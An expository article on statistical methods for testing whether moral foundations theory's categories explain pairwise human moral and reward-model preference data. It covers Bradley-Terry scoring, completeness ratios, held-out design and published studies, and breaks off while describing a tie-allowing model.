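# Statistical tests of whether a predefined moral taxonomy fits human preference data

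## What a moral taxonomy claims and what preference data can test

A moral taxonomy is a list of categories, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, that a researcher chooses before looking at any data and then uses to sort moral judgments. Preference data record which of two acts people choose as worse, or which of two answers they choose as better. Testing a taxonomy against preference data means checking whether its categories account for these choices. They can do so in several senses, and a taxonomy can do well in one sense but badly in another.

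### Moral foundations theory

Proposed lists vary a lot in length. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought justice was the only entry. Richard Shweder, who worked in India, argued for three "ethics" of autonomy, community and divinity. The most heavily tested list, from moral foundations theory (MFT), has five entries. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph drew it up in 2004 by looking for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation.

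*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) ties each of the five foundations to an old problem of social life. Care helps people protect children, fairness helps them gain from two-way partnerships, loyalty helps them form coalitions, and authority helps them get along inside hierarchies. Sanctity, which some papers call purity, began as a defence against disease. The foundations are innate in the sense that the mind has some structure before experience, and each culture builds its own morality on that structure.

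The theory makes four general claims: that this innate first draft exists, that culture edits it, that moral intuition comes before moral reasoning, and that there is more than one foundation. Graham and colleagues say that MFT would have to be abandoned if any of the four turned out to be false. The list of five foundations is not one of these claims. Graham and colleagues expect the list to change, and they allow that the true number might be 5, 27, or 122. A test in which the five categories do poorly is therefore evidence against the list, but not against most of the theory. Preference data cannot test much of the rest of the theory either. The same chapter sets five criteria for calling something a foundation, and preference data bear most directly on one, that the concern is common when people judge third parties. These data cannot show that a concern is innate or that a sound evolutionary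 model explains it.

The list has changed. Liberty, meaning resentment of domination, became a candidate for a sixth foundation, and *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) reported early work toward adding it, using a large web sample. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, which concerns rewards and punishments that match what a person contributed or did. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists usually study.

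The supplement to that paper illustrates why the split was needed. Atari and colleagues gave 840 people in the United States and India new items along with the older questionnaire, which has a single fairness score. Among the Americans, the old fairness score correlated at 0.47 with getting upset at income inequality, but at 0.00 with believing that harder workers should end up with more money. For these respondents, the old score mostly measured equality and missed the other half of what people mean by fairness. Anyone who reports that MFT does or doesn't fit therefore has to say which list they tested, because changing the list after a bad result means the next test is of a different taxonomy.

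Researchers measure the foundations mainly with two instruments. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ, has 30 scored items, six per foundation, and two more that check whether respondents are paying attention. For half of the scored items, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration is to their thinking about right and wrong. One care item is "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". For the other half, they rate their agreement with general statements. Adding up the answers gives each person five scores between 0 and 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care and 12.6 for sanctity.

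The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) describe acts instead of principles. Each is a single sentence in which the reader sees somebody do something, written to target one foundation. In one care vignette, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much better looking than he is. The set includes only vignettes for which at least 60 percent of raters picked the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong. This filter makes the vignettes clearer examples of their foundations, but it also means they were selected partly for fitting the taxonomy.

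People describe their own morality in the MFQ and judge vignettes in the MFV. According to MFT, people judge first and find reasons later, so their judgments are the more natural data for testing the theory. They can rate the vignettes one at a time or, as in one large survey experiment, compare two and choose which is more wrong.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two items is a pairwise judgment. The standard way to turn many such judgments into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a score $s_i$, here a severity score, and sets the probability that a person picks $i$ over $j$ as the worse act to

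$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Suppose slapping a stranger has a severity score of 1.5 and jumping a queue has a score of 0.4. The difference is 1.1, which gives odds of $e^{1.1}$, or about 3 to 1, so the model predicts that people pick the slap as worse 75 percent of the time. If the difference doubles to 2.2, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 to both scores leaves the predictions unchanged, and a severity of 1.5 has no meaning by itself.

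A reward model uses the same formula but computes the score from text. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how well the response matches human preferences. Developers of language models train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the training penalty for one pair as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice. In the example above, if a model predicts a 75 percent chance that the person picks the slap, its penalty is 0.29 when the person picks the slap and 1.39 when the person picks the queue-jumper. A model that treats every pair as a coin flip gets a penalty of 0.69 each time.

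*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common objective for reward models, but its popularity is not evidence that moral judgment works this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation and denies that it makes human values "literally scalar or logistic". It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on pairs held out of training, because the raw scores are not absolute measurements.

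Reward-model data complicates tests of a moral taxonomy in two ways. First, people who compare chatbot answers respond to much besides morality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. A moral taxonomy could fail to fit such data simply because many of the choices were not moral choices. Second, the labels do not always come from people. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* notes that a prompted language model often supplies some or all of them. A taxonomy that fits those labels fits the language model's judgments but may not fit human ones.

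### Three things "it fits" can mean

To put a taxonomy to the test, one builds a model that sees an item only through its categories. Write the severity of act $i$ for person $p$ as

$$s_{pi} = \sum_c w_{pc}\, x_{ic} + r_{pi}$$

Here $x_{ic}$ is how strongly act $i$ belongs to category $c$. With plain labels, it is 1 for the act's own category and 0 for the others. The weight $w_{pc}$ is how much person $p$ cares about category $c$, and $r_{pi}$ is whatever the categories leave out. With plain labels, a model without $r$ gives every care violation the same score, so it predicts that a person choosing between two of them is equally likely to pick either.

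Sufficiency is the claim that the categories are enough to predict choices. If it holds, a model given the full description of both acts predicts no better than one given only their categories. Sufficiency does not require perfect prediction, because people are sometimes inconsistent, and no model can predict the random part of their choices.

Grouping is the claim that acts in the same category are alike. "Alike" could mean that the acts are about equally severe or that the same people find them severe. It is clearer to use only the first meaning, so grouping here means that acts in a category are close together on the severity scale and separate from acts in other categories.

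The individual-differences claim is that when two people disagree about an act, it is mainly because they weigh its category differently. In the formula, people differ in $w$, not in $r$.

A made-up example shows how much these can differ. Three people score the severity of four acts. Two are care violations (kicking a dog, mocking a stammer) and two are loyalty violations (a team captain cheering for the rival side, an employee praising a competitor in public).

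| | Kicks dog (care) | Mocks stammer (care) | Captain cheers rival (loyalty) | Employee praises competitor (loyalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared weights** | | | | |
| Ruth | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Jan | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Personal weights** | | | | |
| Ruth | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Omar | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Jan | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

With shared weights, all three people pick a care violation over a loyalty violation 88 percent of the time and are undecided between two acts of the same kind. The labels predict this exactly, so sufficiency and grouping both hold, and nothing in the text of the vignettes could improve the predictions. But because the three people are identical, there are no differences for the individual-differences claim to explain. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden dimensions behind the correlations among people's answers, but here those correlations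 are undefined because no column varies from person to person. In a real survey, the columns would contain some noise, and the analysis would decompose that noise.

With personal weights, the three people's scores for the two care acts are perfectly correlated (7, 6, 5 and 3, 2, 1), and so are their scores for the two loyalty acts. The correlation between a care act and a loyalty act is zero. Three people are far too few for a real factor analysis, but the same pattern in a large sample would produce two clean factors, care and loyalty, as the taxonomy predicts.

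Average severity is 6 for the dog, 2 for the stammer, 6 for the captain and 2 for the employee, so each category averages 4. A model that uses only the labels and is fitted to everyone's choices together therefore gives each option in every pair a 50 percent chance. Yet all three people pick the dog-kicker over the mocker 98 percent of the time. Fitting separate weights for each person does not help with that pair, because both acts carry the same label. In this example, the individual-differences claim is exactly true, but the sufficiency and grouping claims are both false.

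A taxonomy that uses graded scores instead of the table's labels can also be sufficient without grouping similar acts together. Suppose raters give the dog-kicker 3 for harm and the mocker 1, and give the captain 3 for disloyalty and the employee 1. With a weight of 2 on each category, these scores reproduce the averages of 6, 2, 6 and 2 exactly, although acts in the same category still have very different averages. However, a rater who finds kicking a dog appalling may give it a high harm score for that reason, and the score would then already contain the verdict it is supposed to predict.

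### Which test answers which question

Testing whether the categories are sufficient requires comparing two models on held-out choices, one trained on the categories alone and the other on the full text. If the full-text model predicts better, the text contains predictive information that the categories omit. If the two models perform equally well, the categories may still be insufficient, because the full-text model may have had too little data to learn to use the extra information.

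This comparison reveals little about differences between people when both models learn from everyone's choices at once, as is usual. In the example of the dog-kicker and the disloyal captain with personal weights, Ruth is undecided, Omar picks the dog-kicker 88 percent of the time, and Jan picks the captain 88 percent of the time. Their pooled choices split 50-50, which looks like indifference, and a pooled reward model would miss the disagreement between Omar and Jan even with access to the full text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on how the data were sampled and modelled, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

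Variance shares bear on both grouping and sufficiency. They measure how much of the spread in average severity lies between categories and how much lies within them. In the table, the labels explain 100 percent of the spread under shared weights and none of it under personal weights. In a more realistic, intermediate case, everyone might score the four acts 5, 4, 2 and 1. The labels would then explain 90 percent of the spread, which is excellent grouping, but they would still predict an even split on the first pair when people in fact split 73 to 27. The residuals, the gaps between prediction and observation, show where the labels fail. Under personal weights, the average severities of the dog-kicker and the captain are both 2 points above what their labels predict, and those of the other two acts are 2 points below. This pattern suggests that the taxonomy is missing a distinction between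 grave and petty acts that cuts across care and loyalty.

Factor analysis mainly tests the individual-differences claim, because it analyzes how answers vary from person to person. When a population mostly agrees, a messy factor structure is only weak evidence against sufficiency. Finding clean factors also does not show that the categories predict anyone's choices.

### Rejecting a taxonomy and measuring its error

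Any of these tests is almost certain to reject the taxonomy if the sample is large enough. Taken literally, the label-only model implies that any two care violations are exactly equal in severity, which nobody believes. Suppose people pick one of the two 52 percent of the time, where the model predicts 50 percent. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 2-point gap is too small to detect. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, the gap is four standard errors, and a significance test decisively rejects the taxonomy, even though its error is the same size in both cases.

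So a rejection by itself mostly shows that the study was large. Fitting better than other taxonomies doesn't establish that a taxonomy fits well either, since all of them may fit poorly. Factor analyses of the MFQ illustrate this. Atari and colleagues report that the five-factor model fits better than one-factor and two-factor models but falls well short of the conventional thresholds for good fit, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that the existing models of the questionnaire fit poorly and proposed a revised one.

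It is more useful to measure the size of the error by how much it worsens predictions of people's choices. In the 52 percent case, someone who knew the true split and always guessed the more popular answer would be right 52 times in 100, compared with 50 for someone who trusted the taxonomy and flipped a coin. For the dog-kicker and the mocker, the figures are 98 and 50. A significance test on 10,000 judgments rejects the taxonomy in both cases, even though the error is much larger in the second.

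## Comparing taxonomy-constrained and unrestricted reward models on held-out choices

To measure how much a taxonomy worsens predictions, researchers need a better predictor to compare it with. They usually find one by training several reward models on the same choices and scoring them on held-out choices. The models differ only in which information about each item they can use and how they can combine it.

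### Three models

The weighted-sum model is the most literal version of a taxonomy. It drops the leftover term $r$ from the earlier severity formula and uses one set of weights for everyone, giving $s_i = \sum_c w_c\, x_{ic}$. The model learns only these weights. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model of the same form for chatbot answers, in which an outside evaluator, typically a language model, scores each answer on a list of features and the model takes a weighted sum of the scores.

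The flexible category model uses the same scores but can combine them in any way, so $s_i = g(x_{i1}, \dots, x_{iC})$, where $g$ is whatever function fits best. $g$ can be a set of boosted decision trees or a small neural network. The model can learn that disloyalty counts only when somebody gets hurt, or that going from no harm to some harm matters more than going from some harm to a lot.

The unrestricted model, usually a language model fine-tuned on the choices, computes severity from the full text of the act. All three models put the difference between two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

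If the flexible category model predicts held-out choices better than the weighted sum, the category scores contain information that the weighted sum doesn't use, and the problem may be the formula rather than the list of categories. If the unrestricted model predicts better than the flexible category model, the text contains information about people's choices that the scores lack, and changing the formula won't recover it. A researcher who compares only the weighted sum with the unrestricted model can't tell how much of the gap comes from the formula and how much from the list.

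When each act belongs to exactly one category, the weighted sum and the flexible category model are equivalent, because any function of five labels assigns one number to each label. The two models can differ only when acts have graded scores or several labels.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured the effect of a more flexible formula on PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated answers from 21 language models. Their features were mostly properties of the text, such as length and refusal phrases, rather than moral categories. A linear model trained on ratings put 65.8 percent of held-out pairs in the right order. Boosted trees trained on pairs did 1.11 percentage points better. Training a linear model on pairs with the same inputs accounted for 0.35 of those points, which leaves 0.76 for flexibility. The weighted-sum and flexible models should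 therefore share a training objective, or part of the gap between them will come from the objective rather than from how categories combine.

### Completeness

A log loss of 0.61 means little by itself. It could be poor, or it could be close to the best that anyone can do with inconsistent human choices. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make the point with stocks and planets: 55 percent accuracy is very good for predicting whether a stock will rise and terrible for predicting how the Earth will move. Their remedy is to place a model's error between that of a naive guess and that of the best achievable prediction:

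$$\text{completeness} = \frac{L_{\text{naive}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{naive}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose the models have the following average log losses on held-out choices.

| Model | Log loss | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0% |
| Weighted sum of category scores | 0.625 | 55% |
| Any function of category scores | 0.610 | 67% |
| Unrestricted | 0.570 | 100% |

The flexible category model has a loss 0.083 lower than a coin flip, and the unrestricted model has a loss 0.123 lower, so the categories are 0.083/0.123, or about 67 percent, complete. Of those 67 points, 12 come from using a better formula. The remaining 33 percent depends on information that the category scores don't contain. The absolute differences are small, as they often are with noisy choices. A loss of 0.610 corresponds to a typical probability of 54 percent on the option the person chose, and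 a loss of 0.570 to 57 percent.

The table uses the unrestricted model as the ceiling, meaning the best achievable prediction. Fudenberg and colleagues instead define the ceiling as the best prediction possible from a fixed set of inputs. If the inputs are the category scores, that ceiling is the flexible category model, and the weighted sum is 0.068/0.083, or 82 percent, complete. Two papers could correctly report 82 percent and 55 percent for the same model on the same data, so anyone who reports completeness has to name the ceiling. Fudenberg and colleagues also point out that a model far below the ceiling for its inputs needs a better formula, while a model already near it needs new inputs.

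A lookup table that records the best prediction for every distinct case in the training data can estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy, but only with many observations per case. A set of 100 vignettes makes 4,950 pairs, so 20 judgments of each pair would take 99,000 judgments, which is expensive but possible. The method doesn't work for chatbot answers, because almost every pair is new. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the common substitute, which is to treat a flexible machine-learning model as a stand-in for the best achievable prediction. Here, that model is the unrestricted reward model.

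Completeness also depends on which pairs the researcher shows people. Suppose two care violations have severities of 5 and 4, two loyalty violations have severities of 2 and 1, and the true choice probabilities set the ceiling. If people only compare a care violation with a loyalty violation, plain labels are 97 percent complete. If people compare all six possible pairs equally often, the labels are 87 percent complete. If they only compare acts in the same category, the labels are zero percent complete. The taxonomy and the people's morals are the same in all three cases. Since some experiments pair acts only across categories, a high figure from one of them may be due in large part to the choice of pairs.

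Ordinary completeness scores the best-fitting version of a theory, so part of the score may come from fitting. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, addresses this with "probabilistic completeness," which treats a theory as a formula plus a distribution over plausible parameter values. A rule is drawn from that distribution without fitting anything to the evaluation sample, and its expected error is scored on the same scale. In a test on how people value gambles, rules drawn from earlier literature kept 85 percent of the fitted completeness for expected utility theory, 66 percent for cumulative prospect theory, and 3 percent for disappointment aversion.

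Moral foundations theory lists categories but gives no weights, so a researcher would have to take the weights from earlier samples. If completeness then fell from 67 percent to nearly zero, the list would still be a useful set of inputs, but not a theory that predicts a new group's choices in advance. Neither version of completeness shows whether the model would have fitted any possible data set, which is what restrictiveness measures.

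### What to hold out

Setting aside a random fifth of the comparisons is usually a mistake when the set of vignettes is fixed, even though it is the easiest way to make a test set. The vignette about kicking a dog might then appear in 400 training comparisons and 100 test comparisons, and an unrestricted model could do well on the test comparisons by memorising how severe people find that vignette, without learning anything about cruelty. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each vignette, and no access to the text, would do about as well.

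That comparison still tests only whether these particular acts differ in severity within their categories. But a moral taxonomy is supposed to organise moral judgment in general, including judgments of acts nobody has written up yet. To test that, the researcher has to hold out whole acts, so that no comparison involving a test act appears in training. Reworded versions of the same act should all go in either the training set or the test set.

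Holding out acts uses up data quickly. If a fifth of the acts are test acts, only 4 percent of random pairs consist of two test acts. Another 32 percent mix a test act with a training act, and these are safest left out or reported separately because the unrestricted model has already learned about one of the two acts. Rotating through five groups of acts still covers only about 20 percent of all pairs. To reduce this loss, researchers can divide the acts into groups before collecting data and pair them mostly within groups.

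The test set should also consist of whole participants, for the same reason. Chen and colleagues divided their participants into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine, repeating the procedure three times. They also scaled the features using only the training participants. When they tested personal weights, they estimated them from the held-out participant's conversations other than the one they were predicting. In a vignette study, a new participant could first judge 30 pairs of training acts to set their weights, and then judge pairs of test acts, which would count towards the score.

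### Uncertainty about the gap

For each held-out comparison, subtract the unrestricted model's log loss from the flexible category model's. The average of these differences is the information gap, 0.040 in the example. The tempting standard error divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of comparisons, but that treats 50 answers from one person as 50 independent facts, and does the same with every comparison that involves the same act. A rough model of the difference for person $p$ comparing acts $i$ and $j$ is

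$$d_{pij} = \mu + a_p + b_i + b_j + e_{pij}$$

where $\mu$ is the true gap, $a_p$ is how much more the unrestricted model helps with this person than with others, $b_i$ and $b_j$ are the same for the two acts, and $e$ is the rest. With $P$ people, $I$ acts and $N$ comparisons spread evenly among them, the variance of the estimated gap is about

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{4\sigma_b^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

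The factor of 4 appears because every comparison involves two acts. Suppose 400 people make 20,000 comparisons among 40 held-out acts, and the standard deviations are 0.10 for people, 0.05 for acts and 0.35 for the remaining variation. The naive standard error is 0.003, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.035 to 0.045. The correct standard error is 0.017, which gives an interval of 0.007 to 0.073. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from having only 40 acts. Spreading the same 20,000 comparisons over 200 acts would narrow the interval to 0.022 to 0.058, while recruiting more people to judge the same 40 acts would barely narrow it.

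Resampling is easier in practice than estimating these variances. The analyst draws people with replacement, separately draws acts with replacement, and weights each comparison by the product of the number of times its person and each of its two acts were drawn. The analyst then recomputes the losses and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval, which tends to be slightly too wide. Completeness should be recomputed within each draw because its numerator and denominator vary together. If the unrestricted model barely outperforms random guessing, the denominator is close to zero and completeness becomes meaningless, so it is better to report the gap itself.

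Published intervals are often simpler. Chen and colleagues resampled only participants. This is reasonable for PRISM, where participants wrote their own opening messages and so seldom judged the same answers, but it would make the intervals far too narrow in a study with 40 shared vignettes. They also kept the trained models fixed, so their intervals omit the variation from retraining. Fudenberg and colleagues base their intervals on the spread of the error across test groups, which works for a moral taxonomy only if no two groups share acts or people.

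### Keeping the contest fair

If the unrestricted model is undertrained, any taxonomy will look like a better fit than it is. A weighted sum with five weights needs perhaps a few hundred comparisons, while a language model may still be improving after tens of thousands. Liang suggests training the unrestricted model on different amounts of data. If its held-out loss is 0.590 with a quarter of the data, 0.578 with half and 0.570 with all of it, the loss is still falling, and the true information gap is probably larger than 0.040. If the loss has leveled off, the estimate is more trustworthy.

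Existing reward models may not be good enough either. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that adding hand-made features helped text-based reward models predict preferences, even though those features came from text the models already had. A simple precaution is to give the unrestricted model the category scores as well as the text. It can then make any prediction the flexible category model can, so if it still predicts held-out choices less accurately, the problem is in its training.

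Either both models must have personal weights or neither. A pooled model misses disagreements like the one between Omar and Jan, so if only the taxonomy model has personal weights, it may predict held-out choices better because it accounts for differences between people, which is not evidence that its categories are sufficient. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) personalises an unrestricted model by learning several shared reward functions from the data and giving each user a weight on each function. If there are as many shared functions as taxonomy categories, both models have the same number of weights per person.

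Estimating these weights requires longer histories than most datasets have. The PRISM participants had a median of six conversations. Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's feature weights from two random halves of the conversations, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. The best source of personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better pooled model. People did differ in stable ways, especially in how much they liked long answers, but six conversations were too few to identify each person's preferences.

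Length and formatting cause the most trouble for this comparison in chatbot data. In PRISM, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points on the 100-point rating scale, the largest association of any feature. Chen and colleagues designed seven features to match attributes that participants were asked about, such as safety and creativity, and these raised the explained variance in ratings from 19.5 to 22.6 percent. Five features that the survey never mentioned, including length and the use of lists, raised it to 23.1 percent. An unrestricted model that learned to use such features would beat a model limited to a moral taxonomy without having found any moral consideration that the taxonomy lacks.

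The fix is to add length and formatting to all three models, and to replace the coin-flip baseline with a model that uses only those features. But the PRISM participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so controlling for length may remove some of what a category is meant to measure. Reporting the gap with and without the controls at least shows how much it depends on them.

A cleaner option is to build pairs of answers in which style varies independently of the values expressed. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *EVALUESTEER*, using 16 combinations of verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Existing reward models tended to favor style over values when the two conflicted. The "correct" answers come from constructed user profiles, so the results are about reward models, not people, but human raters could judge pairs built in the same way.

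### The closest worked case

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of the whole comparison, although it learns its features from the data instead of using a moral taxonomy. It therefore shows what a short list of readable features can achieve when researchers don't have to justify the list beforehand.

Movva and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, to describe each difference with about 4 of 32 features. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", and they checked each description against a second language model's annotations. They used the human choices only in the last step, when they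 fitted a logistic regression to predict the choices from the features.

The comparison covered seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, and used AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The sparse features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67 percent of the reward model's gain over chance. (This is the mean of the percentages for each dataset; dividing the two average gains gives 65 percent.) The reward model had 3 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter version did no better in general, reaching 68.7 percent accuracy against 68.6 on the largest dataset. Model size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low ceiling set by the reward model.

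Results varied widely around the average. The features reached 93 percent of the reward model's gain on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models; 77 percent on PRISM; and 30 percent on HH-RLHF, an older set of comparisons from Anthropic. Movva and colleagues take this as a sign that some datasets are harder to explain with simple rules. That may be right, but they compared a weighted sum with an unrestricted model, with no flexible model in between. The 70 percent shortfall on HH-RLHF could come from missing features or from features whose effects don't simply add up.

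An earlier study got a very different result on part of the same data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF on 23 features chosen in advance, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression on these labels predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, compared with about 72 percent for a 52-billion-parameter preference model. The regression's gain over chance was therefore about 97 percent of the preference model's gain.

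Some of the difference between 30 and 97 percent comes from how the studies measured performance. One used AUC and the other accuracy, and Sharma and colleagues took their ceiling from an earlier paper instead of training a rival model on the same 15,000 pairs. The source of the features probably matters more. A language model that judges which of two answers is more truthful may partly be judging which is better, which would be leakage. A moral taxonomy scored by a language model could have the same problem, so a figure of 97 percent for care, fairness and loyalty is a reason to suspect leakage.

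### Values that the data cannot test

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences people express from "measurable preferences", which are the features that differ between the two options in a dataset. If both answers to every question are secular, or both are traditional, we can't tell from the data which kind people prefer. In the weighted-sum model, category $c$ affects a choice only through $w_c(x_{ic} - x_{jc})$. When the two scores are always equal, this term is zero, so the weight can't be estimated from such comparisons, however many there are.

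If a dataset contains no sanctity violations, neither model can learn anything about sanctity from it, so they tie on that value. A completeness of 95 percent on such a dataset would therefore not show that the taxonomy handles sanctity well, or even includes it.

The way the options were produced largely determines what can be measured. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone, and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed in content, such as whether they brought up social justice. Differences in content leave much more for a moral taxonomy to predict. Before collecting any judgments, a researcher can check for these differences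 by calculating, for each category, the share of pairs in which the two options have different scores.

Even when answers differ on a moral category, the category's weight in a reward model may not reflect annotators' moral views. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A taxonomy with an environmental category would have predicted these choices well, with a large negative weight, but it would have been wrong to interpret that weight as a moral view.

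### Moral taxonomies still lack this test

Recent papers on reward models built on moral foundations or on Schwartz values, another list from psychology, mostly don't report an unrestricted baseline. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to run the full comparison on human choices.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. It builds personal reward models as weighted sums of six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The fitted models ordered 86 to 91 percent of response pairs the same way as the true models. But the annotators were simulated, and Freedman generated their choices from weights on the same six foundations. The high agreement shows that the method can recover people's weights if the taxonomy is true, but it doesn't test the taxonomy itself, because nothing else could influence a choice in this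 simulation.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use 19 Schwartz values and people's survey answers to make a chatbot's advice express a user's priorities. They state that they are not trying to predict users' choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses a dictionary of moral-foundation words to describe existing reward models. It finds, for instance, that those built on Google's Gemma rank care words higher than those built on Meta's Llama. A vocabulary that is useful for describing a model can still be a poor basis for predicting choices. Outside chatbot data, researchers have compared simple and flexible models on the Moral Machine, a large collection of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

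### Why the unrestricted model is an imperfect ceiling

A reward model gives each item a single score, so it cannot fit some patterns of choice even with unlimited data. Suppose 70 percent of people pick A as worse than B, and 70 percent pick B as worse than C. The log-odds are 0.85 for each pair, so the scores imply log-odds of 1.69 between A and C, meaning 84 percent should pick A as worse than C. If only 60 percent do, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that a single score per item fits exactly if and only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero, whereas in this example they add up to 1.29.

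Xing tested the single-score model on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an item. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs remained. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent expected by chance ($p = 0.008$). The single-score model is therefore false for these data, but it increases prediction loss by only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. That is 0.0009 on the log-loss scale used here, compared with an information gap of 0.040 in the worked example. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles even if every individual is consistent. Moral comparisons may behave differently, and checking would require many judgments of the same pairs.

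Cycles can distort a ranking more than they raise the average loss. In one of Xing's examples, 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 88 percent prefer B to C. A majority prefers A in each of its comparisons, but the best-fitting scores put B first because B beats C by so much. Xing attributes such patterns to uneven attention. When a difference is large but hard to notice, people split nearly evenly, as they would over a trivial one. An even split between two care violations may therefore mean that readers missed what separates them. A model that predicts the choice directly from both items is not restricted to a single score for each, but it would still learn indifference where readers overlooked a difference.

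People's inconsistency in their own choices also limits how accurate any model can be. Researchers can measure it by showing the same people the same pairs again, after long enough that they have forgotten their answers. Suppose people repeat their earlier choice 82 percent of the time. If every pair were equally uncertain, people would choose their more likely answer 90 percent of the time, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and the best possible accuracy would be 90 percent. If they were instead certain about 64 percent of pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, the repeat rate would be the same, but the best possible accuracy would be 82 percent. A repeat rate of 82 percent therefore puts the ceiling on accuracy between 82 and 90 percent.

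On the log-loss scale, the same repeats imply a best achievable loss between 0.25 and 0.33, far below the unrestricted model's 0.570. Measured against that range, the categories in the worked example are about 19 to 23 percent complete, compared with 67 percent when measured against the unrestricted model. The lower range assumes a predictor that has each person's exact leanings on every pair, which no reward model trained on a few dozen answers per person will match. It is still a useful check on the 67 percent figure, which only compares the taxonomy with the best model trained so far.

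## How much of moral severity the categories explain

Held-out comparisons measure how well categories predict choices. Researchers can also use the choices to estimate each act's severity, then calculate how much of the variance in severity the categories explain. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) did this for moral foundations theory in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*. They mainly wanted to know whether people on the left and right have different moral intuitions. Their model also estimates the share of variance explained by the five foundations, but the left-right results are the better test of the taxonomy.

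### Two survey experiments

The polling company YouGov ran the first experiment in February 2022. It used 74 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes: 26 for care, 14 for authority, 13 for loyalty, 12 for fairness and 9 for sanctity. Each of 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States saw six random pairs. For each pair, they chose which act was more wrong or answered "They are about the same". In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work (fairness) and another punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain (care). With a few answers missing, this gave 9,472 British comparisons and 14,063 American ones.

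The survey software picked two foundations first and then the vignettes, so each foundation appeared equally often, but vignettes in foundations with more vignettes appeared less often. The average vignette appeared in 380 American comparisons. A typical sanctity vignette would have appeared about 625 times, and a typical care vignette about 216 times because there were more care vignettes.

In the second experiment, run in April 2023, 2,321 Americans compared items from the MFQ. Half saw pairs of abstract considerations and chose which was more relevant to their moral thinking. The other half saw pairs of general statements and chose which they agreed with more. Nobody compared a consideration with a statement, so the 13,926 answers don't directly show how items of one type rank against items of the other.

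### The model and the variance share

The model is a Bradley-Terry model with two additions. The first allows for ties. A person calls act $i$ worse than act $j$ only if the difference in severity clears a threshold $t$:

$$P(i \text{ worse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j - t)}}$$

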